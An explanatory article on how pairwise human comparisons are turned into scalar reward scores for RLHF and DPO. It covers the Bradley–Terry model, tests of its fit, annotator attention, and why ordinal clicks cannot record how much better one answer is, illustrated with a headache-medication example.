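# What Pairwise Comparisons and Scalar Reward Models Leave Out of Human Preferences

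## From human comparisons to a reward score

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This alone does not make it a good assistant, because the text contains bad advice as well as good. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer with a single number, called a scalar reward. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

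Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take paracetamol for a headache that ibuprofen hasn't relieved. Answer A says in three sentences that most adults can take both at the doses on the packets, that ibuprofen is a poor choice for people with a stomach ulcer or kidney disease, and that a sudden, severe headache needs a doctor. Answer B says in one line that this is fine because the two drugs work in different ways. An annotator, who may be a person or an AI model standing in for one, reads both and clicks on A. The training data now contain the prompt, the two answers and that click.

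### The pipeline

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, gave the method its standard form. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, then moved on to comparisons.

1. The researchers sampled between four and nine answers to each prompt from their models.
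2. A contractor ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was a fast way to collect them. The prompts numbered about 33,000.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons. It was itself a language model, with the last layer replaced so that it put out one number for a prompt and an answer.
4. They trained the policy, meaning the chatbot seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

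The last step carries a penalty. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and π_ref the policy as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy can drift to odd answers that the reward model overrates.

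The method spread because of its results. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that original.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Step 3 needs a rule that links scores to clicks. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

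$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equivalently, the score gap equals the log-odds of A winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and A should win 73% of the time. If the gap is 2, A should win 88% of the time.

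| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scored answer wins | Odds | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The two right-hand columns give the training loss, the quantity that fitting drives down. For one comparison it is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

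where r_w is the score of the winning answer and r_l that of the losing one. Making the average loss as small as possible is the same as choosing the scores under which the recorded clicks were most probable. Each click for A widens the gap a little and each click for B narrows it, and a surprising click pushes harder. At a gap of 1, a click for A pushes with a force of 0.27 and a click for B with 0.73. If 73 annotators in every 100 choose A, the two forces cancel and the gap stays where it is.

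Real datasets seldom contain 100 clicks on one pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. One click is too few to estimate a pair's win rate, and training on that pair alone would keep widening the gap between the two scores. Training on other pairs limits the gap, so the 73% is an estimate pooled over comparisons that the network treats as alike. Nathan Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, notes that developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

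Because the gaps between scores add up, the formula also implies that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Equivalently, the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the whole model can be derived from this requirement, as the statistician I. J. Good did in 1955. Whether people's choices meet the requirement has to be tested.

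### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the formula and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known solution to the penalised objective above. The best policy takes the old probability of each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

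Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer and very expensive to estimate. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\,\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\,\bigr]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a score gap written entirely in terms of the policy's own probabilities, which goes straight into the loss:

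$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad s_i = \beta\,\bigl[\,\log \pi(y_i|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)\,\bigr]$$

Here s_w and s_l are the scores that the policy's probabilities imply for the winning answer y_w and the losing answer y_l.

Take β as 0.1, and suppose training has made answer A about 150 times likelier than it was and answer B about 150 times less likely. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the gap is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the implied chance that A wins is again 73%. (Such factors are less drastic than they sound, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its words.)

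DPO is simpler to run than RLHF because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without sampling new answers during training, but it does not extract more information from each comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) separates two approximations in RLHF: turning pairwise preferences into one score per answer, and relying on a reward model to score answers unlike those it was trained on. DPO removes the second approximation but still reduces pairwise preferences to one score per answer.

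Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Like Z(x), the constant cancels when two of those answers are compared. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't show that a medical answer with a score of 2 is as good as a poem with a score of 2.

### History

The statistics long predate chatbots. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer's impression of a specimen varies from one look to the next, so the better of two specimens does not always win. The proportion of wins shows how far apart the two are on the scale. The experimenter must first specify the attribute to judge. In its basic form, the law applies to a single observer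 who judges each pair many times and may not answer "equal". In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone put the ideal at several hundred judgements per pair. It seemed safe to Thurstone to extend the law to a group, so long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices".

RLHF data violate most of these conditions. Annotators often judge which answer is "better" overall, the judgments come from many people, and most pairs are judged only once. Even when researchers name an attribute, they may not define it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but mostly let crowdworkers decide what the two words meant.

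Thurstone's scale was based on the normal curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed the logistic version while rating chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two versions usually fit data about equally well. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled that interest in the method came from taste testing, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters' senses tire when judging many samples at once. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in one comparison out of ten, and the other chose it in seven out of ten. When the choices were pooled, the three diets' scores did not differ significantly, and Bradley attributed the real effect to the judges' disagreement.

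*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the model into modern AI training. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and trained a policy on a reward fitted to their choices. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Contractors could choose the left clip, choose the right clip, rate the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a win for each clip and discarded the "unable to compare" responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to written summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general instructions in 2022.

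### An ordinal judgement and a cardinal score

Ordinal feedback shows which answer is better, while cardinal feedback also shows by how much. Pairwise comparisons are ordinal, but a reward model fitted to them gives each answer a numerical score. The gap between two scores reflects how often people choose one answer over the other, not how much better it is, so a gap of 2 does not necessarily represent twice the difference in quality of a gap of 1.

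Thurstone's framework already allowed for two differences in quality to be noticed equally often without being equal in size. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of three specimens in which B beats A in 71% of judgements and C beats B just as often, although one of the two differences in quality is 1.5 times as large as the other. Impressions of some specimens vary more, which makes the larger difference harder to notice. Something similar can happen with the headache answers. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, 99 in 100 annotators might choose the clean one, which gives a reward gap of 4.6. If one answer contains a dangerous dose that most lay readers miss, perhaps 60 in 100 choose the safe one, and the gap is 0.4.

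Training then treats the gap's size as a measure of how much better one response is than the other. By the formula for the best policy, with β at 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of producing A over B by 2.7, and a gap of 4.6 multiplies them by about 100. Training in this example would therefore push the policy much harder toward correct spelling than toward avoiding the overdose.

### Why developers chose comparisons

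Comparisons were used partly because they are quick. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The contractors were comparing clips of a second or two; comparing two medical answers carefully takes longer. Comparisons also need no shared scale, since two annotators may disagree about what deserves four points out of five and still agree that A is better than B. And recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so people who could not write a good answer themselves can still compare answers.

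The claim that comparisons are more consistent than ratings has weaker support than its frequent repetition suggests. Christiano and colleagues said people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and gave this as their main reason for using comparisons, but they reported no measurement of it. When they tested the two formats in an experiment, comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, and neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. But a program that knew the true reward produced both kinds of label, so the experiment shows which format is easier to learn from when the labels are perfect, not which one people give more reliably. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that comparisons were the most efficient signal, and suggested that annotators might edit answers or write criticisms of them instead.

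### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer rely only on comparisons for this training. Where a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, they reward the correct result directly. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as what developers fall back on when no right answer exists, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. In an answer to the headache question, one can check the dose against a reference, but not how much warning a worried reader needs.

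Developers can also build comparisons from tasks with checkable results. They can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. They can also ask for a text in lower case only, ask again without that condition, and use a few lines of code to identify the response that meets it. Lambert reports that, in such narrow domains, these automatic pairs can work better than pairs judged for quality.

AI models now do much of the judging that people once did. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early step, still used human comparisons for helpfulness but took feedback on harmlessness from a model. Typically, the developer gives a language model the question, both answers and written instructions. One widely used set of instructions, which Lambert reprints, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. The model writes a short explanation and then gives a single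 verdict of A, B or a tie. A pipeline that trains only on the verdict discards the explanation. Lambert finds that such judges tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

Human annotators also often give more detail than a choice between two responses. Some interfaces offer five grades from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and Anthropic's early one had eight grades and no tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley–Terry loss. Four of the seven training methods that Raheja and Pochhi tabulate are based on the Bradley–Terry model. It is hard to tell how common each practice is inside the large companies, because they publish little about their data. Lambert, who has commissioned such data at the AI company Hugging Face, calls its collection the most opaque part of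 the process.

### What "A is better" does not record

The click on answer A does not show whether A was slightly better or B was dangerous. Nor does it show whether the annotator was sure, or could not decide and clicked because the form required it. It does not show how A would compare with a third answer, C, which might beat A and yet lose to B. It does not record who was judging or for whom, though a nurse and a patient may want different things from the same reply, and the right reply changes if the person asking has kidney disease. One pair cannot express a preference about the pattern across many answers, such as how often a chatbot should send people to a doctor. The click combines accuracy, safety, tone and length into one verdict, so it does not show whether the annotator would ever trade some safety for a friendlier tone. It also leaves out the reason for the choice, so a reward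 model may learn from it that warnings are good, or only that longer answers are better.

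## Checking what a fitted Bradley–Terry score recovers

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives scores for almost any set of comparisons, even if people's choices don't follow its formula. If the choices do follow it, the scores will reproduce the true win rates given enough data. Scores fitted to choices that don't follow it look no different from good ones. Developers can't tell the two cases apart with most preference datasets, because annotators judge each pair only once. To find out, they have to collect extra comparisons.

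### What a click and a score can hold

One pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome is predictable. When A beats B 73% of the time, each comparison carries about 0.84 bits. Even a full bit may have nothing to do with the answers, since an annotator who chooses by tossing a fair coin also produces one bit per comparison. Estimating a win rate takes many judgements of the same pair. After 100 judgements, an observed rate of 73% still has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of about 4 percentage points.

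Small errors in a win rate become large errors in a score when one answer nearly always wins. Raising the win rate from 50% to 51% widens the score gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% widens the gap by 0.70. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) therefore advises comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

Scores also have no fixed zero, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change how they compare, and that constant can differ between prompts. This doesn't matter when training only compares answers to the same prompt. It does matter if a developer keeps every answer that scores above 1, or uses the prompts with the lowest average scores to identify the chatbot's weaknesses.

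Nor do the scores show which prompts matter more, since a gap of 1 can rest on a drug dose or on a rhyme.

Comparing answers to different prompts would fix each prompt's constant relative to the others. Sun and colleagues got better reward models this way, especially when the two answers to a single prompt were similar. But their annotator was a reward model, which can score any answer, while a person asked whether an answer about headaches is better than a limerick must first decide what the comparison means.

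### The loop test

In the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of a win equal a score gap, and score gaps cancel around a loop. Going from A to B, from B to C and back to A returns to the starting score. So if any set of scores fits, the log-odds must satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}+\log\frac{p_{CA}}{1-p_{CA}}=0$$

where p_AB is the chance that A beats B, and the same must hold for every longer loop. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse as well. If every loop sums to zero, give one answer the score 0 and find each other score by adding up log-odds along any path to it. Two paths that gave different scores would together form a loop with a non-zero sum, so all paths agree. The proof needs a chain of comparisons that links all the answers, and it needs every win rate to lie strictly between 0 and 100%.

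Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C only 40% of the time. The log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.41, which add up to 2.39. Bradley–Terry scores can fit the win rates exactly only if this sum is zero, so no scores fit here. These majorities form a cycle, but the test is stricter than a search for cycles. If A beat C 60% of the time, every majority would agree with the order A, B, C, but the sum would still be 1.58. The sum is zero only if A beats C about 88% of the time.

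Most preference data can't fail this test. A dataset with two answers per prompt has no loops, so some score gap fits any win rate. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time. The comparisons implied by one such ranking form many loops, but they are always consistent with each other.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach an equivalent condition from the records themselves. Take any two answers to one prompt, A and B, and write s_AB for the share of records in which A beat B, and s_BA for the share in which B beat A. Some score fits exactly when there is a positive number h for each answer such that

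$$\frac{s_{AB}}{s_{BA}}=\frac{h_A}{h_B}$$

The score is then the logarithm of h. Multiplying these ratios around a loop cancels every h and leaves 1, but in the example the product is about 11.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of Sun, Shen and Ton's (2024) paper, gives one set of assumptions under which annotators would produce such data. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal error to each value and picks the answer that comes out higher. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which is the same for every pair. Requiring the same distribution for every pair is the demanding part, because it means a dangerous dose is as easy to notice as a spelling mistake that lowers an answer's value by the same amount.

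A developer can also produce data that fit without asking anyone to judge. Pukdee and colleagues show that the condition holds whenever the winner and the loser are independent draws from two separate sources. Say a strong model writes all the winners and a weak model writes all the losers. The fitted score is then

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y|x)}{p_-(y|x)}$$

where p₊ and p₋ are the chances that the strong and the weak model write answer y. An answer that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one scores 1.1. The fit is perfect, yet the score measures only which model probably wrote the answer. If the strong model is also the wordier one, long answers score well. So data can pass the loop test and still teach the wrong thing.

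Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence between winner and loser as a warning, for instance when someone wrote the winner by editing the loser. However, such dependence does not prove misfit.

Independence between winners and losers is sufficient for a Bradley–Terry fit, but not necessary. For example, when annotators choose between two samples from the same model and follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the winners and losers depend on each other.

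### What training returns when no score fits

Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, with closeness measured by the KL divergence, which also sets the penalty in RLHF. For a single pair with true win rate p and predicted win rate q, this is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is the extra loss per comparison from predicting q when the true probability is p, and it is zero only when q equals p.

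The proof starts with the average loss over all clicks on one pair, which is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This equals D plus the loss that a perfect prediction would still incur, which doesn't depend on the scores. Lowering the training loss therefore means lowering the average of D over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores fits exactly, D can reach zero for every pair, and training a flexible enough network on unlimited data recovers the true win rates for the pairs in the data.

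In the three-answer example, no scores bring D to zero. When each pair is compared equally often, the best fit matches each answer's total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 113 in all, B wins 100 and C wins 87, so the fitted scores are about 0.175 for A, 0 for B and −0.175 for C.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 54% |
| B over C | 73% | 54% |
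| A over C | 40% | 59% |

All three predictions are far off, and the last is on the wrong side of 50%. You can't detect these errors from the scores. A different group of annotators who chose at the rates in the right-hand column would produce the same three scores and the same average training loss, 0.686, and for that group the model's predictions would be exactly right.

Training a policy on these scores carries the error over and can enlarge it. If β is 0.1 and the three answers start out equally likely, the formula for the best policy gives A a probability of 83% and C a probability of 2.5%, even though 60% of annotators choose C over A.

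The scores also depend on how many comparisons each pair gets. Suppose the developer collects ten times as many comparisons of A with C as of any other pair. The win rates stay the same, but the scores become about −0.15 for A, 0 for B and 0.15 for C, which reverses their order.

More data doesn't remove the misfit. Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then altered them so that no scores fit exactly but the best-fitting scores stay the same. They trained on both versions with up to 131,072 comparisons. The learned scores approached the same target in both, but average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data and only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data.

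Even a Bradley–Terry score that fits its data exactly covers only the kinds of comparison in that data. In another experiment, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs reached 82% accuracy, while the models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety reached 74% and 75%. An existing reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model.

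### Uneven attention

Xing offers an explanation of how misfits arise even when every annotator would, on reflection, agree about the value of each answer. In this model the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is the attention that this difference gets, and η is a pull unrelated to it, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty in RLHF.) If attention is the same for every pair, it only stretches or shrinks the scores. If it varies between pairs, the loops generally stop summing to zero.

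Annotators may split evenly because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few of them notice. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers similar scores in both cases, which is worrying for safety because the flaws that matter can be hidden.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Xing's example has three answers worth 2, 1 and 0 on reflection. The result at one setting Xing checks is as follows.

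| Pair | True gap | Attention | Win rate of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority picks the better response in every pair, but the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B first. Suppose B and C both give a paracetamol dose in tablets and C's dose is wrong. Annotators comparing the two easily see the mistake. A gives the right dose in milligrams and adds a useful warning, but few annotators comparing it with C convert the units, so A beats C only narrowly.

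A bigger network or more clicks of the same kind won't solve this, because the clicks determine only the total η + βΔ. Xing proves that many combinations of value, attention and pull explain any set of win rates equally well. Even when the level of attention β is known, the number of clicks needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many clicks. The loop test catches only some of these problems. For example, annotators' steady liking for a familiar format adds a fixed bonus to each answer in that format, so the loops still sum to zero.

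The evidence that attention varies this much comes from a simpler task, in which people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Xing reanalysed 31,854 of these choices by 25 people and found that the effect of a given difference between the bars varied sixfold from person to person. Response times also gave some information about the size of the difference, while single choices gave almost none. Judging angles is very different from judging medical advice, and the measured effect reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention.

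Xing also ran a loop-based test on 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The misfit was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but it was small. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, against about 0.10 in the three-answer example. Pooling votes over many people and prompts could produce the same pattern, so the result is evidence against a single score per chatbot, but it doesn't show that attention is the cause.

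### When only the order has to be right

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that many uses don't need accurate win rates. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which answer is picked. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is optional and propose an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won without using the competing answer as input.

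The classifier usually did as well as the Bradley–Terry model or better at picking the best of 500 answers, in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. It also held up better as labels got noisier, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The argument assumes that a true score exists and that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true gap is larger. The first assumption fails in the three-answer example, where a majority prefers some other answer to whichever one the reward model picks. The second fails in Xing's example, where annotators make more mistakes on the gap of 2 than on one of the gaps of 1. The simulated annotators in the experiments were designed to satisfy both assumptions, so the 12,000 runs can't show how often real annotators satisfy them.

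RLHF uses the size of the scores as well as their order, as the formula for the best policy showed. If three answers start out equally likely and β is 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to a policy that gives the best answer 67% of the time and the second-best 24%. Scores of 0, 1.9 and 2 keep the order but change those figures to 49% and 44%. The difference is serious if the second-best answer contains a dangerous dose, but best-of-three sampling would never reveal it because it uses only the order.

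Score sizes also affect the speed of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling but can make policy training arbitrarily slow. Training is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly equal scores, which barely push the policy in any direction.

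They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true standard. One test reward kept the standard's ranking of every answer but moved the scores closer together. Although it ranked every pair correctly, the policy improved much more slowly with it than with ordinary reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward stops improving sooner and may get worse.

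The defence therefore holds for best-of-N sampling where a true order exists, but not for policy training, where the sizes of the scores matter. A score of a given size may mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) checked 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt.

### A procedure for checking the fit

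A developer can test the fit on a small part of the data.

1. **Repeat some comparisons.** Choose a sample of pairs and have many annotators judge each one independently, with the order of the answers shuffled. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used ten annotations for each of 1,000 evaluation prompts. Ten are enough to spot a lopsided pair, but a 73% win rate still has a standard error of 14 points.

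2. **Close some loops.** For some prompts, collect three or more answers and have annotators judge every pair separately, not as a ranking. Add up the log-odds around each loop, counting an extra half win for each side so that a clean sweep doesn't give an infinite value. With 20 judgements per pair, the loop sum of 2.39 in the example is nearly three times its standard error. Fifty such loops cost 3,000 judgements. Subtler misfits need far more: if A beat C 80% of the time instead of the required 88%, it would take about 400 judgements per pair to reach the same certainty on one loop. Pooling many comparisons helps. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give a formal test whose sensitivity grows with the number of options as well as with the number of repeats, so a few repeats per pair can be enough when there are many options.

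3. **Compare predicted with observed win rates.** Do this on pairs that the reward model did not train on. A common method, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses, sorts predictions into bins and compares each bin with its actual share of wins. Look at individual pairs too, because errors can cancel within a bin: if half the pairs with a predicted rate of 60% really stand at 80% and half at 40%, the bin looks perfect. To judge whether the misfit exceeds chance, simulate clicks from the fitted model with the same number of judgements per pair, refit, and see how often the simulated misfit is as large as the real one.

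4. **Re-examine the even splits.** Where a pair divides annotators equally and safety is at stake, give it to someone with more time or expertise. If the split disappears, the difference was hidden, and more clicks from the original annotators would have been a poor way to find it.

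## Recording how much better one answer is

If many annotators miss a dangerous dose, correcting it can produce a smaller Bradley–Terry gap than correcting a spelling mistake. Even if they all notice the dose, nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer for both mistakes, so the two gaps are about the same. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use the case where everyone notices to argue that developers should collect cardinal feedback, because information about how much better one answer is can change which chatbot is best overall.

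### One large gain against two small ones

Their example compares two models on three prompts.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A, which avoids a critical error | 100 |
| Second prompt | B, which has better spelling or style | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B, which has better spelling or style | 0.2 |

Model B wins two prompts out of three, but model A's answers are worth 99.6 more in total. Bradley–Terry scores can still favor model B. If the better answer wins 99% of the time on each prompt, the score gap on each prompt is 4.6, and B comes out ahead by 9.2 to 4.6.

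Adding up values across prompts needs some justification. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a developer's preferences between models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent (the usual axioms of expected utility), then the developer ranks models by

$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y)$$

where π(y|x) is the chance that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the value of that answer. The ranking doesn't change if one adds a constant to all the values for one prompt, or multiplies every value on every prompt by the same positive number. It can change if one multiplies the values on a single prompt. So it does no harm that comparisons leave each prompt's scores without a fixed zero. The harm comes from the lack of a common unit across prompts.

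Their impossibility proof uses this gap and is short.

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better medical answer and model B writes the better limerick.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One cares more about the medical answer and prefers A overall. The other is building a poetry assistant and prefers B.
3. Perfect annotators working for either developer produce the same data: A wins the medical prompt and B wins the limerick.
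4. A training algorithm that uses only these data must therefore choose the same model for both developers.
5. Whichever model it chooses is the wrong one for one of them, so no such algorithm can always choose the preferred model.

More clicks wouldn't help, because the two developers' clicks would still be identical. The proof doesn't depend on annotators disagreeing, since each developer has a single consistent preference. It does require that the developers have to choose between A's medical answer and B's limerick. If training could produce a third model with both, the clicks would be enough to identify it as the best.

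Trade-offs of this kind seem to be common in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. A better model might have improved on all of them, but DPO traded performance on some prompts for performance on others, with no data on which ones mattered.

### Queries as voters

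The proof doesn't show how bad the wrong choice can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, answer this by comparing training to an election. They assume that a language model has already learned a set of strategies for answering, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which query. There are far more possible queries than the model can tell apart, so it can't match each one with its ideal strategy. Each query is like a voter and each strategy like a candidate. RLHF acts like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by its average rate of winning against the other options.

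Their small example has three queries and three strategies. The model can't distinguish the queries, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The values below fit the example. A strategy gets two Borda points for coming first on a query and one for coming second.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
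| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C is the best by a wide margin but never comes first. It loses to A by 0.1 on two queries and beats A by 0.9 on the third. Comparisons record this as two losses and one win.

Zhao and colleagues then prove that no cleverer algorithm can avoid the problem in general. Even with unlimited comparisons, no noise, and freedom to request new comparisons during training, there are always some values for which

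$$\frac{\text{average value of the best reachable policy}}{\text{average value of the trained policy}} \;\ge\; c\sqrt{m}$$

where m is the number of strategies and c is a constant. The ratio on the left is called distortion in the theory of voting. With four times as many strategies, the guaranteed worst case is twice as bad.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of queries that the model can't tell apart. Strategy 1 is best for queries in group 1, strategy 2 for those in group 2, and so on. The algorithm receives all these rankings and outputs a mix of strategies. At least one of the first ten strategies must then get a probability of 10% or less; say it is strategy 7. Suppose also that strategy 7 is worth almost 1 on the queries in group 7, where every other strategy is worth almost nothing,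 and that on all other queries every strategy is worth about 0.01. These values are consistent with every ranking the algorithm received. Its policy earns at most 0.1 × 0.1 from group 7 and 0.9 × 0.01 from the rest, for a total of 0.019. Always using strategy 7 would earn 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 400 strategies and 20 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of nearly eleven.

This is a worst case, with values chosen to make the algorithm perform badly. It rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate the usual loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the same ratio with people as the voters, but the loss here arises even if all annotators agree.

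If annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in value, a developer can infer the size of the gap from their error rate, and earlier theoretical work found that RLHF can then reach the best policy. Zhao and colleagues reply that this works only if the developer knows how errors depend on value. Suppose an answer worth u beats one worth v with probability u/(u + v). An answer worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.3 in 75% of comparisons, and so does an answer worth 0.09 against one worth 0.03. The developer therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether much or little is at stake in a query, and the guaranteed worst case now grows in proportion to m itself. The loop test wouldn't detect a problem either, because these win rates fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the logarithm of the value as the score.

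### Why careful strategies lose

Careful answers often resemble Strategy C in the example. A chatbot that always asks about kidney disease before recommending a painkiller wastes a little of most people's time, but for the few who have the disease, the question may prevent serious harm. Annotators who judge one conversation at a time will usually prefer the quicker answer, so the careful chatbot narrowly loses many comparisons and wins a few in which its answer is enormously more valuable.

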